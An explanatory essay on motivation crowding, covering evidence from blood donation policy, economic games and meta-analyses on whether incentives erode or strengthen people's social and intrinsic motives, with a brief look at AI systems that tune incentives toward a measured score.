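# Can optimizing incentives to win approval erode the motives it relies on?

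## Incentives, motives and the assumption that they add up

Motivation crowding is the effect that a reward or penalty has on people's other reasons for doing something. People give blood, pay taxes and help colleagues partly because they care about others, enjoy the activity or think it is expected of them. Governments and employers add payments and fines, and researchers have begun to train AI systems to choose such incentives. Since the early 1970s, economists and psychologists have argued about whether added incentives weaken people's other reasons.

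Between 2014 and 2018, the Chinese provinces of Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Hebei began giving frequent blood donors privileges such as free bus travel and free outpatient consultations. Researchers compared these provinces with 27 that had no such scheme. They estimated that the scheme raised donations by 3.5% by the end of its second year and by 7.7% by the end of its fifth, according to BMJ Group's *Findings from China show promise and could be applied in other countries*, a January 2026 summary of the study. The data end in 2018, so the fifth-year figure must rest on Zhejiang, which started first. The share of donors who passed health screening did not change significantly.

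Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether people in Zhejiang are now more or less willing to give blood without a reward. The old donors may still give for the same reasons as before, while the bus pass has attracted some new ones. Or some of the old donors may now see donating as a way to earn the pass, and would stop if the province withdrew it. The donation counts could be the same in both cases. A planner (the person, institution or AI system that sets the incentives) can usually observe only measured cooperation, meaning recorded cooperative acts, whatever their motive.

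### How the sum can come out

An incentive is a reward or penalty, such as the bus pass, attached to an action to change how often people take it. Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do something for its own sake, as when a child draws for fun. Social preferences are motives such as altruism, reciprocity and fairness that lead people to give something up to help others, as when someone spends a lunch hour giving blood for a stranger. A norm is a shared expectation about what people do and ought to do. For example, in an office where everyone stays until the work is finished, anyone who leaves early needs an excuse. These categories partly overlap. In *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, a survey of economic experiments, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012) count the intrinsic pleasure of helping as a social preference.

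Economic models usually treat an incentive and a person's other motives as quantities that add up, so the incentive changes costs and benefits but leaves the other motives as they were. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call this the separability assumption. It is harmless in a model of someone choosing between apples and oranges, but it may not be in a model of blood donation. In an invented town, 100 residents give blood each month without reward, and a bus pass would bring in 20 more through its value alone.

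| Case | Direct effect of the pass | Effect through other motives | Donors per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | +20 | 0 | 120 |
| Crowding out | +20 | −8 | 112 |
| Strong crowding out | +20 | −30 | 90 |
| Crowding in | +20 | +5 | 125 |

In crowding out, the incentive weakens other motives, so its total effect is smaller than its direct effect. In strong crowding out, this loss exceeds the direct effect, and the incentive reduces the behavior it rewards. In crowding in, the incentive strengthens other motives, so its total effect is larger than its direct effect. The pass might do this if residents took it as a sign that the town values its donors.

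Only strong crowding out lowers the number of donors. With ordinary crowding out, the number rises from 100 to 112, and a planner who did not know to expect 120 would report a success. If the town later cancels the pass, the number may return to 100, or it may drop to 92 if the lost motivation does not recover.

The economist Thomas Schelling told Bowles and Polanía-Reyes a story that sounds like strong crowding out. He worked in the Executive Office of the President in the early 1950s. Friday meetings there often ran into the evening and resumed on Saturday morning, and nobody complained. After the President ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the Saturday meetings virtually disappeared. The staff may have lost their sense of doing something important, or the chairman may have stopped calling meetings once they cost money. The story fits both explanations equally well.

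That ambiguity is common outside the laboratory. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes identify crowding out by comparing an incentive's total effect with the direct effect that the payoffs alone predict. An experimenter can calculate the direct effect in a game played for money, because the experimenter sets the payoffs, but nobody has a reliable figure for it in a real office or town.

### Two games

In the public goods game, four players each receive 10 coins. Each player decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplies the fund by 1.6 and divides it equally among the four, so a contributed coin returns 1.6 coins to the group and 0.4 to its giver. If *c*ᵢ is what player *i* contributes, that player ends with

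10 − *c*ᵢ + 0.4 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄).

Each player ends with 16 coins if everyone contributes everything, and with 10 if nobody contributes. If one player keeps all 10 while the other three give everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12. Every coin contributed costs its giver 0.6 coins whatever the others do, so players who cared only about their own earnings would give nothing.

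Real players do give, at least at first. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, ran a version with equal division and found that contributions declined over ten rounds, as earlier experimenters had found. To study the motives behind such contributions, Fischbacher and Gächter (2009), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, gave 140 students in Zurich 20 tokens each, with the same returns per token, and asked how much each would contribute if the others gave on average 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. About 55% were conditional cooperators, who give more when others give more. Another 23% would give nothing regardless of what the others gave. The rest either raised their contributions up to a point and then lowered them, or fitted no pattern.

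An incentive in this game could be a bonus of 0.2 coins for each coin contributed, which cuts the giver's loss from 0.6 to 0.4. The bonus by itself gives nobody a reason to contribute less. If contributions fall anyway, either what players want or what they expect of one another has changed.

In the gift-exchange game, an employer offers a worker a wage, and the worker then chooses how much costly effort to supply. A self-interested worker would supply the minimum, so experimenters interpret effort that rises with the wage as reciprocity. Cooperation in this game can fall even if the motive to reciprocate doesn't change. Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein (2025), in *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation*, found that crowding out came mostly from lower wages, not from a change in how workers' effort responded to the wage. Someone who recorded only effort could have mistaken the effect of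 lower wages for a loss of goodwill among workers.

### The dispute over paid blood

The modern argument began with Richard Titmuss, a British scholar of social policy, whose 1970 book *The Gift Relationship* compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with the largely commercial American system. *The Gift of Blood* (Titmuss, 1971) estimated that about half of the 8 million units collected each year in the United States were bought and sold, and that only 7% came from people giving freely to strangers. In New York City, the share from such volunteers fell from 20% in 1956 to about 1% in 1966. In one study of 68 heart-surgery patients, 53% of those who received mainly commercial blood developed hepatitis, compared with none of those who received mainly volunteers' blood.

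Titmuss also held that the market damages the willingness to give. The MIT economist Robert Solow reconstructed the argument in *Blood and Thunder*, a 1971 review: ordinary people have a large fund of altruism, and even a little commerce diminishes it, because donors realize that others are selling what they offer as a gift. Solow accepted that payment made blood more dangerous, since people who need the money have a motive to conceal an illness, but he found the rest far-fetched. He had skipped many blood drives without ever thinking about the market in blood, and he guessed that the causation ran the other way, with paid collection growing where there were already too few volunteers. He also thought Britain and the United States differed in too many respects for comparing them to settle the question. He agreed that economizing on altruism would be a false economy if it destroyed more altruism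 than it saved, but thought Titmuss had not shown that this happens.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected in 1972 that a market for blood only adds a choice, since anyone who wants to give blood can still do so. Arrow saw neither evidence nor a theoretical reason that sales to some people would reduce giving by others, and preferred to rely on prices where possible rather than use up "the scarce resources of altruistic motivation". The philosopher Peter Singer replied in *Altruism and Commerce* (1973) that nobody had shown altruism to be scarce in the way that oil is, and that it might grow with use and shrink without it. Singer noted that donations rose 31% in England and Wales between 1961 and 1967, while American blood banks that relied mainly on unpaid donors collected less than before.

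Those trends are some evidence against Arrow's view, but they do not rule out Solow's reversed causation. Because they only count donations, they also cannot distinguish a loss of altruism from, for example, a change in who organizes blood drives. Titmuss did survey British donors, and nearly 80% of the 3,800 answers expressed a sense of responsibility for others. But nobody in Britain was selling blood, so the survey had no comparison group exposed to a market.

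Psychologists approached the problem differently. From 1971, Edward Deci and others paid people to do puzzles they already enjoyed, then watched what happened once the pay stopped. In the 1990s, the economist Bruno Frey brought the two lines of work together under the name "crowding out". *Incentivizing Blood Donation* (Niza, Tung and Marteau, 2013) explains that economists still look for reduced supply while the incentive is in force, whereas psychologists look for reduced motivation after it ends.

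Niza and colleagues also note that Titmuss predicted worse and costlier blood but, contrary to a common account, not less of it. They pooled five randomized studies of incentives for donors and found no detectable effect on whether people gave. The odds of donating were 1.22 times as high with an incentive, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.91 to 1.63, a range that includes a modest loss and a sizable gain. Even a true effect of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean either that nobody cared about a gift card or that the card's appeal exactly offset a loss of altruism. Niza and colleagues knew of no study that had followed blood donors after the incentives ended.

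Titmuss's book nevertheless prompted the United States to reorganize its collection of whole blood around voluntary donation, as the sociologist Kieran Healy recounts in *Last Best Gifts*. But paid American donors now supply 75% of the world's plasma, according to AABB's *Examining the Future of Volunteer Blood Donation* (2025).

### Motives, beliefs and norms

Much of this dispute does not distinguish between three things an incentive could erode: a person's motive, their belief about others, and a group's norm. Eroding any one of them can lower contributions by the same amount, but they do not recover in the same way.

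The public goods game makes the first two easy to tell apart. A player who always gives half of what she expects each of the others to give will give 4 coins if she expects 8, and 1 if she expects 2. If her expectation drops from 8 to 2, her contribution falls by three quarters even though her motive hasn't changed. To separate the two in practice, Fischbacher and Gächter also had their students play ten rounds with changing partners, and paid them for accurately guessing what the others would contribute. The students moved their guesses partway toward what they had seen in the previous round. Contributions declined mainly because people on average only partly matched what others gave, so each round's shortfall lowered expectations for the next.

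An incentive can lower people's expectations of others without weakening anyone's willingness to cooperate. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes give the example of a tax authority that announces stiff penalties for underpayment and so reveals that cheating is common. Honest taxpayers may then feel foolish. In principle the authority can repair this damage if it can show that most people do pay. Fischbacher and Gächter cite an experiment by James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after a simple restart of the game, which suggests that people who contribute little have not necessarily lost their willingness to give.

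If the motive itself has weakened, better news about other people may not be enough. Recovery then depends on whether the motive is weaker only while the incentive is in place. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes illustrate this with their own move to Italy, where they eat much more pasta than before. If they go back to potatoes and *arepas* on returning home, their taste was state-dependent, meaning it varied with the situation. If they keep eating pasta, their preferences were endogenous, meaning living in Italy had taught them a lasting taste. State-dependent motives return when the planner removes the incentive, but endogenous ones may take years to rebuild, since people acquire many of them while young.

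A norm is harder to restore one person at a time, because it consists of what many people expect of each other. Singer reported finding it hardest to be considerate among people whose norm was to act selfishly, and much easier when others expected altruism. Suppose overtime pay has led an office's employees to believe that only a fool works Saturdays for free. An employee who would still gladly come in now risks looking foolish to colleagues, and canceling the overtime pay does not change the colleagues' minds. For the old norm to return, enough of them would have to change their expectations at about the same time.

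### Tuning incentives toward a score

An AI system that tunes incentives is given a number to raise, such as total contributions, votes or ratings. It tries a rule for rewards and penalties, records the resulting score, adjusts the rule in whatever direction raised the score, and repeats this many times. Koster and colleagues used this method to design a rule for dividing the common fund in their investment game, with players' votes as the score. Training on live participants would have been too slow and expensive, so they used virtual players, neural networks that had learned to imitate human players. The method does not require measuring why people contribute. Two rules that win the same number of votes receive the same score, even if one strengthens players' willingness to contribute without reward and the other weakens it.

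## How an incentive changes motives while it is in force

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes include motives separately in their equation for how much people contribute, so that they can distinguish an incentive's effect on motives from its effect on payoffs. Their model covers state-dependent motives, which depend on whether the incentive is in force. Lasting changes in motives require a different model.

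### A model with a place for motives

Imagine a resident who can spend time clearing a path that the whole village uses. Each extra hour costs the resident more than the last, in tiredness and lost leisure. Five quantities determine the benefit of working another hour:

- φ (phi) is what the resident personally gains from each hour that anyone spends on the path.
- *s* is the subsidy that the planner pays per hour.
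- λ₀ (lambda-zero) is the strength of the resident's social preferences when there is no subsidy: what an hour of helping is worth to the resident apart from any material gain.
- λc is the categorical effect, the proportion by which the mere presence of a subsidy changes that motive, whatever the subsidy's size.
- λm is the marginal effect, the further proportional change for each unit of subsidy.

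When there is a subsidy, the marginal benefit of contributing is

φ + *s* + λ₀(1 + λc + *s*λm).

The resident works until the next hour would cost more than this. Without a subsidy, the marginal benefit is φ + λ₀. If λc and λm are both zero, separability holds and the subsidy adds exactly *s*. Negative values mean crowding out, and positive values mean crowding in. Strong crowding out occurs when the lost motivation outweighs the subsidy:

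*s* + λ₀(λc + *s*λm) < 0.

In an invented example, φ is 4, λ₀ is 10, and the resident works one hour for each unit of marginal benefit. With no subsidy, the resident works 14 hours. If λc is −0.3 and λm is zero, any payment, whatever its size, removes 3 of the 10 units of motivation. A subsidy of 2 then gives 4 + 2 + 7 = 13 hours, which is less than with no subsidy. A subsidy of 5 gives 16 hours, which looks like a success but is less than the 19 hours that separability would give. A purely categorical effect can therefore make a small incentive reduce the hours worked even though a larger one increases them.

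A marginal effect, by contrast, grows with the subsidy. If λc is zero and λm is −0.05, each unit of subsidy adds an hour directly and takes away half an hour by weakening the motive. If λm is below −0.1, every increase in the subsidy reduces the hours worked, so the planner can't fix the problem by paying more.

Because λ₀ multiplies both effects, an incentive can crowd out the most motivation in people who cared most to begin with. Someone with a λ₀ of zero has no such motivation to crowd out and responds as in the textbook model.

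### A bonus that raised contributions and weakened motives

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimated the two effects using an experiment from Irlenbusch and Ruchala's *Relative Rewards within Team-Based Compensation*. In the experiment, 192 German students played a public goods game in which even a purely self-interested player had a reason to contribute 25 units. In some teams, the highest contributor also won a bonus of either 12 or 60.

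| Bonus | Self-interest predicts | Separability predicts | Observed average | Observed beyond self-interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 37.04 | 37.04 | 12.04 |
| Low | 30 | 42.04 | 38.27 | 8.27 |
| High | 50 | 62.04 | 53.12 | 3.12 |

The high bonus raised contributions by 16 units, or 43%, but it gave self-interested players reason to contribute 25 units more. The contributions that self-interest cannot explain therefore fell by 9 units, from about 12 to about 3.

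Contributions with the low bonus did not differ statistically significantly from contributions with no bonus. The high bonus did increase contributions significantly. Students competing for it contributed about what purely selfish players would have, as the remaining difference of 3 units was not significant.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes then drew a straight line through the two bonus averages. Each unit of bonus raised contributions by 0.31, compared with the 0.42 expected under separability, so marginal crowding out removed 26% of the bonus's effect. When the line is extended back to a bonus of almost nothing, it gives a contribution of 34.55, about 2.5 units below what students contributed without a bonus. On this estimate, the mere presence of a bonus removed 21% of the original 12 units. However, two points are weak evidence for a line, and the 21% depends on extending it beyond the data.

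Students competed with their teammates for the bonus, so a considerate student might have contributed less to let a teammate win. In that case, some of the missing 9 units would reflect social preferences rather than their loss. When Irlenbusch and Ruchala removed the shared team reward and left only the contest, students contributed even less than self-interest predicts, which a loss of generosity alone would not explain.

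The equation can represent a loss of motivation, but it doesn't explain why λc or λm would be negative. Researchers have proposed several psychological explanations, each predicting harm from different incentives.

### Bad news about the planner

People can infer from an incentive what the person who chose it wants and expects of them. Fehr and Rockenbach, in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, tested this in 2003 with students recruited at the University of Bonn. In their trust game, an investor and a trustee each started with 10 units. The investor could send any amount to the trustee, and the experimenters tripled it. The investor also stated how much the trustee should send back. The trustee could then return any amount, including nothing. Each pair played once and anonymously, so a selfish trustee had no reason to return anything.

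In a second version of the game, the investor could threaten a fine of 4 units if the trustee returned less than requested. The trustee knew whether the investor had made this threat or had chosen not to.

| | No fine available | Fine threatened | Fine available but waived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 24 | 30 | 15 |
| Average amount sent | 6.5 | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Share of tripled amount returned | 40.6% | 30.3% | 47.6% |
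| Investor's earnings | 11.3 | 9.2 | 13.8 |

Trustees returned about 10 percentage points less when investors threatened a fine than in the game where no fine existed, and 7 points more when investors could have threatened a fine but visibly chose not to. Investors who waived the fine had also sent more, which by itself would bring larger returns. After adjusting for the amounts sent and requested, Fehr and Rockenbach estimated that threatening the fine cut the amount returned by 4.56 units compared with waiving it. Part of that difference arose because trustees rewarded investors for waiving the fine.

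Threatening a fine reduced returns most when the investor was greedy. Returning two-thirds of the tripled amount would have left both players with equal earnings. When investors asked for more than that, trustees returned 60.1% if the investor had waived the fine and 22% if the investor had threatened it. Nearly half of these threatened trustees returned nothing. When investors asked for two-thirds or less, the threat lowered returns only from 43% to 35.2%, which chance could easily explain. Fehr and Rockenbach concluded that sanctions destroy altruism when they reveal selfish intentions and leave it intact when they seem fair.

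Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out a less psychological explanation. A greedy request costs more to satisfy, so a selfish trustee who would have met a small request may prefer to pay the 4-unit fine. They also cite an experiment in which Daniel Houser and colleagues had 532 American students play a similar game, with chance imposing the fine in some cases. When the request was large compared with the fine, returns fell whether the investor or chance had imposed the fine. A trustee learns nothing about the investor from a fine imposed by chance, so bad news about the investor cannot be the only reason returns fall.

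The trust game also supports the prediction that incentives can erode more social motivation in people with stronger social preferences. Iris Bohnet and Yael Baytelman had 353 senior American executives play it with and without an option to punish low returns. The option reduced returns from the executives who had given more in a separate game, in which they chose how much money to give someone else.

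Investors may keep using a threat even when it costs them money. Fehr and Rockenbach repeated the experiment with 50 new pairs, this time showing the investors how earlier trustees had responded with and without the threat. Still, 34 of the 50 investors threatened a fine. They seem to have wanted to punish cheats.

### A switch to a market frame

An incentive can also affect what people think is appropriate. Taking $5 for helping a neighbor move house turns a favor into a badly paid job. James Heyman and Dan Ariely tested this in 2004 by asking people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. Compared with no payment, a small payment greatly reduced the willingness people reported, and a moderate payment increased it. Using the same method as for the team bonus, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of money reduced willingness to help by 27%.

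Heyman and Ariely also gave students real tasks. The students put in less effort for a small cash payment than for no pay. They worked about as hard for a small amount of candy as for no pay, but when the experimenters mentioned the candy's cash value, effort again fell below the unpaid level. The candy was the same in both cases, so the mention of money made the difference.

These results fit a switch from a social to a market frame, but the evidence is indirect because Heyman and Ariely did not measure the motive that the switch is supposed to suppress. A team of anthropologists and economists came closer to measuring it in 15 societies, which ranged from hunter-gatherers to factory workers in Accra, Ghana. In one game, a player divided a sum of money between themselves and a passive recipient. In another, an onlooker could pay to fine a player whose division seemed unfair. Although the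 possible fine gave players a reason to be more generous, offers rose significantly in only two societies and fell significantly in four. In Accra, they fell by 30%.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that followers of Islam or Christianity gave 23% more than other players in the game without fines, but this difference shrank to 7% of its former size once fines were possible. A player's economic need, measured by number of children at a given income and wealth, became a much stronger influence. The fine seems to have turned a moral decision into a financial one. However, everyone played the game without fines first and the game with fines last, so experience with the earlier games may have contributed to the change.

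Jian Li and colleagues found similar evidence in brain scans. The threat of a sanction reduced activity in a brain region that was more active in trustees who returned more money, and increased activity in a region that researchers associate with weighing costs and benefits. This fits a change of frame, though activity in a brain region is only a loose guide to what someone is thinking.

A new frame can also change how people expect others to behave. Relabeling a bargaining game as an "exchange" between buyers and sellers makes people less generous in some experiments. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes note that, in at least one case, the label seems to have changed people's beliefs about what others would do rather than their own preferences.

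### Aversion to control

People who enjoy deciding for themselves may resist an incentive because it limits their choice. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, studied this in a game between a principal, who resembles an employer, and an agent, who resembles an employee. The principal first chose whether to require a minimum level of production or leave the agent entirely free. The agent then chose how much to produce, at a personal cost and to the principal's benefit. A selfish agent would produce exactly the minimum if there was one, and nothing otherwise. A principal who expected selfish agents would therefore always impose the requirement.

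In an experiment with 804 Swiss students, most agents produced less when the principal controlled them by imposing a minimum on their production. The experiment tested three levels of the minimum. At the low and medium levels, fewer than a third of principals imposed it. According to Bowles and Polanía-Reyes, those who did earned half as much as trusting principals at the low level and a third less at the medium level. Over half of the controlled agents produced only the minimum, which confirmed the principals' low opinion of them.

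Most of these agents also said they saw the requirement as a sign of distrust, and they were right: the principals who imposed it did expect less of them. The experiment therefore can't separate a dislike of control from a reaction to learning that the principal distrusts them. In a later variant by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, agents imposed the control themselves, and the negative reaction disappeared. This suggests that people object more to having someone else restrict them than to the restriction itself.

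The size of the original effect has not held up well. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the low and medium treatments four times with 476 subjects. They again found that control had hidden costs, but these were usually too small to cancel much of its benefit. In the terms used here, Kosfeld and Falk found strong crowding out, while the repetitions mostly found ordinary crowding out. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the outcome as mixed. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) also describe the laboratory evidence from different countries as mixed, with varying shares of control-averse people.

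Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also used Kosfeld and Falk's questionnaire to ask their subjects how motivated they would feel in imagined workplaces. The answers were as negative about control as the original ones. They then ran the game with 228 further subjects who received a flat fee whatever they chose, and the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits. People seem to object to control more strongly when their choices don't affect their pay. Nobody who answered the sofa question had to lift anything, so those answers may similarly overstate the effect of a small payment.

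Two field studies had different results on whether control harms performance at work. Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Adverse effects of control?*, introduced a control mechanism into an existing work relationship on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid jobs. Performance fell, mainly on difficult tasks and mainly among workers who had shown motives other than money. Control made no difference on simple tasks. *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, which used data from nearly 3,000 households, found little sign of harm. The workers reciprocated good treatment, but they worked hardest when their reward depended on what they did. The results are compatible if control harms performance only where good work depends on effort that the employer can't easily specify.

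### What a reward does to a good reputation

In a 2006 model by the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, people do good partly to be seen, by others or by themselves, as good people. A reward can weaken this motive. It makes the deed weaker evidence of good character, because the person may have done it for the money. This can happen even if people don't read the reward as a sign of distrust or see the deed as a market transaction.

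Suppose a town has 40 generous residents who give blood without payment and 60 others who do not. Anyone who sees a donor can be sure that the donor is generous. The town then offers 3 coins per donation, and 40 of the other residents start giving. If all the original donors continue, only 40 of the 80 donors are generous, so the chance that a donor is generous falls to one-half. If being seen as certainly generous is worth 10 coins to a generous resident, that resident loses 5 coins' worth of reputation and gains 3 coins in cash, and may stop giving despite caring about patients as much as ever.

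If this is what happens, payment should do more damage when other people are watching. Ariely, Anat Bracha and Stephan Meier tested that prediction in 2009 with 161 American students, who raised money for charity by doing a task. Some of them also earned money for themselves, and some made their choices in public. In Bowles and Polanía-Reyes's summary, payment increased effort in private but substantially reduced it among students working in public for a good cause. A general dislike of payment, or a switch to a market frame, would not by itself explain why privacy reverses the effect.

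Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker but similar. Jeffrey Carpenter and Caitlin Myers studied 217 volunteer firefighters, some of whom received small stipends. The stipends increased turnout at fires among those who cared little about their image but had no detectable effect among those who cared more. One would expect this if the appeal of the money and the damage to reputation roughly canceled out.

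In Sweden, Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson offered 262 students the chance to take a health exam to become blood donors. Offering payment reduced the share of women who accepted from 52% to 30%, and had no effect on men. When students could give the payment to charity instead, the reduction disappeared. This fits the reputation model, because students who donate the money can still show good character, but the model does not explain why women and men responded differently.

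### Fines and votes that strengthen motives

In some experiments, incentives changed behavior more than their payoffs can explain. In 2004, Juan Camilo Cardenas had 265 rural Colombians, who depended on local ecosystems, play a game about a shared resource. Each player chose how much to extract, and extracting more benefited that player but left less for everyone. With no fine, villagers extracted 44% less than the amount that would have maximized their own earnings. A small fine for taking too much lowered that amount, and villagers then extracted 55% less than the new, lower amount. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes treat the change from 44% to 55% as a one-quarter increase in the strength of social preferences.

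Raising the fine had almost no further effect, less than 6% of what self-interest would predict. Cardenas inferred that the fine had worked as a signal that drew the villagers' attention to their common interest. In the model, this is a positive λc and a strongly negative λm.

But when Cardenas introduced the fines, he also announced the extraction level that would be best for the group. The announcement may account for some or all of the effect. Villagers who faced no fine but could talk to each other held back much more than those under either fine. In an earlier experiment by Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis with 112 Colombian forest dwellers, a fine with a low chance of inspection made players more self-interested.

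Pietro Vertova and Roberto Galbiati's experiment with 210 Italian students helps to separate the effect of a moral message from the effect of money. They told some students that they had an obligation to contribute a certain amount, although nothing forced them to. This statement had a larger effect with a weak monetary incentive than without one. A stronger incentive did not raise contributions further, and it had no effect without the stated obligation.

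People also respond differently to sanctions they have chosen. Jean-Robert Tyran and Lars Feld had 102 Swiss students play a public goods game with a mild sanction for not contributing. Average contributions did not change significantly when the experimenters imposed the sanction, but compliance was much better when groups adopted the same sanction by referendum. One possible explanation is that a vote shows players that their peers disapprove of free riding (keeping one's own money while benefiting from what others give).

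Groups that vote for a sanction may already be more cooperative. *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, addressed this problem with an experiment. Players voted on whether to change the payoffs in favor of cooperation, and a computer decided at random whether to honor the vote or override it. Players who had voted the same way could therefore get the same rule either from the vote or from the computer. The rule raised cooperation more when it came from the vote. This is better evidence that the choice itself matters, but it doesn't show that the choice strengthened anyone's motives. Players also learn from a successful vote that others want cooperation, and conditional cooperators would respond to that without any change in their own preferences.

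### What separates the cases

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes argue that whether incentives do harm or good depends on what they mean to the people who face them, not on payment or punishment as such. This explanation could fit any result after the fact, so it is useful only if it identifies features that a planner can check in advance.

One of these seems to be who gains from the incentive. In Fehr and Rockenbach's game, the investor did not receive the fine, but stood to gain if the threat made the trustee send back more. In other experiments, group members can pay to fine those who contribute little, and the experimenters reshuffle the groups after every round so that nobody profits from having punished anyone. Low contributors who are fined give more afterward, partly because they fear losing money. But messages of disapproval that do not reduce the recipient's earnings also raise contributions,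 and shame explains this better than concern for earnings does. Peer punishment can also lower contributions. In some places, players fine the people who contribute most, and these people then contribute less.

The effect of an incentive also depends on whether people know what it is for. When day care centers in Haifa, Israel, introduced a fine for parents who collected their children late, late pickups doubled. When Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, their use fell by 94% in two weeks. A publicity campaign preceded the Irish tax, whereas the Haifa fine came without any justification. Shoppers also chose bags deliberately and in public, while parents could be late through bad luck, with few people noticing. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody knows how much the price alone would have reduced bag use in Ireland, so the 94% fall does not establish crowding in.

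Making an incentive public can help or harm, depending on what others learn from it. Being paid in public hurt the reputation of Ariely's students because it gave them a selfish reason for doing good. Erte Xiao and Daniel Houser found that publicity helped when the incentive was a punishment. In their public goods game with 72 American students, weak penalties crowded out cooperation when only the punished player knew about them, but promoted it when the whole group was told about them anonymously. A public penalty reminds everyone of the norm, while the punished player may see a private one as a small price for breaking it.

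The evidence is best for the effect of letting people choose the incentive themselves, because Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman randomized whether they did. Evidence for the other features mostly comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways at once. Houser's experiment also shows that removing a selfish planner does not always remove the harm, since fines imposed by chance still did harm.

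Even a planner who knew all these features could misjudge how people would interpret an incentive. Bohnet and colleagues let investors in a trust game take revenge on trustees who betrayed them, by reducing the trustees' earnings. With this option, many more Saudi investors trusted their partners than without it, while many fewer American investors did.

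## How often incentives crowd out motives, and by how much

A single experiment cannot show how often incentives change motives. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes looked for every economic experiment that allows a test of separability and found 50. Their tables cover more than 26,000 subjects from 36 countries. They classified the experiments by what seemed to explain the results.

| Explanation | Share of the 50 experiments |
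|---|---|
| The incentive changed what seemed appropriate | 49% |
| The incentive conveyed bad news about whoever set it | 29% |
| People disliked losing their autonomy | 25% |
| The incentive affected which preferences people learned | 18% |
| The incentive strengthened other motives (crowding in) | 31% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some experiments fit several explanations. For example, 14% fit both of the first two.

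These shares do not measure how often incentives erode motives in ordinary life. The experiments are about sharing and social dilemmas, where, as Bowles and Polanía-Reyes warn, people have motives that incentives can crowd out. They think the results may apply to blood donation and community service, but are of little relevance to shopping or cleaning hotel rooms. They also had no common scale for comparing effect sizes across games, so a slight effect counts as much as a large one. The tally may also be too high if surprising results are easier to publish than results that confirm textbook predictions. When other researchers repeated Kosfeld and Falk's experiment on control, for instance, the hidden costs were usually smaller than in the original.

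### Average effects on cooperation and performance

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) is a meta-analysis that averages 187 effects from 76 papers on social dilemmas such as the public goods game. Each effect is expressed as *d*, the difference in average cooperation with and without an incentive, divided by the standard deviation, which describes how much individuals differ. The average effect was 0.51 for rewards and 0.70 for punishments. Both are conventionally medium-sized, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Balliet and colleagues also checked whether unpublished failures might have inflated these averages, but if anything, studies with larger effects seemed to be missing.

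In this kind of game, then, incentives usually raise cooperation, and strong crowding out is the exception. But these are total effects, so we cannot tell from them whether cooperation rose by less than the payoffs alone would predict, as it would under ordinary crowding out. Balliet and colleagues also excluded trust games, where Fehr and Rockenbach found that threatening a fine backfired.

Incentives seem to do much less for performance. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 economics papers, on outcomes such as school grades, blood donations and output at work. They converted each estimate to a partial correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely performance follows the incentive after allowing for other factors. In most papers, the typical estimate was between 0 and 0.2.

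Cala and colleagues then corrected for publication bias, the tendency of some results to get published more easily than others. A study with a standard error of 0.1 (a measure of its imprecision) needs an estimate of about 0.2 to be statistically significant, while one with a standard error of 0.02 needs only about 0.04. If researchers or journals prefer significant positive results, imprecise studies will therefore tend to report larger effects than precise ones. They found this pattern, and extended the trend to a hypothetical study with a standard error of zero to estimate the average effect without the bias. It was about zero in field experiments and 0.07 in laboratory experiments, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14. Correction methods that rely on different assumptions gave similar results.

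On the same scale, Balliet and colleagues' averages would be about 0.25 and 0.33. Part of the gap may be because a player can contribute more just by deciding to, while getting better grades also takes ability and time.

An average effect of zero could mean that crowding out canceled the direct effect of the money, or that the money never had much effect. Cala and colleagues consider both possibilities. People may enjoy even tasks that researchers classify as dull, and so have some enjoyment to lose, or thinking about the reward may distract them from the work. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite a program in 250 American urban schools where paying students for test results had almost no effect, while paying them for things like reading a book had a modest one. Perhaps the students wanted the money but didn't know how to raise their scores, in which case crowding out would explain little of the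 result.

Incentives may also change who performs well, and at what. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli et al., 2014) pooled 183 samples from school, work and physical activities, covering 212,468 people. Intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at between 0.21 and 0.45, and it still predicted performance when there were incentives, though less well when those incentives depended directly on performance. Cerasoli and colleagues compare this weaker link to crowding out, but a strong incentive could also weaken the correlation by making bored and interested people alike work hard, without making anyone less interested. Intrinsic motivation was the better predictor of the quality of performance and incentives were the better predictor of its quantity, so measuring only quantity could miss much of what intrinsic motivation contributes.

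### What a positive effect can hide

In Irlenbusch and Ruchala's experiment with team bonuses, the high bonus raised contributions by 16 units, whereas the payoffs alone implied an increase of 25. Someone who knew only the first number would have concluded that the bonus worked and left other motives intact, which Bowles and Polanía-Reyes call a common misinterpretation. Many experiments do not establish how much the incentive would have changed behavior if motives had stayed the same, so their results cannot rule out ordinary crowding out.

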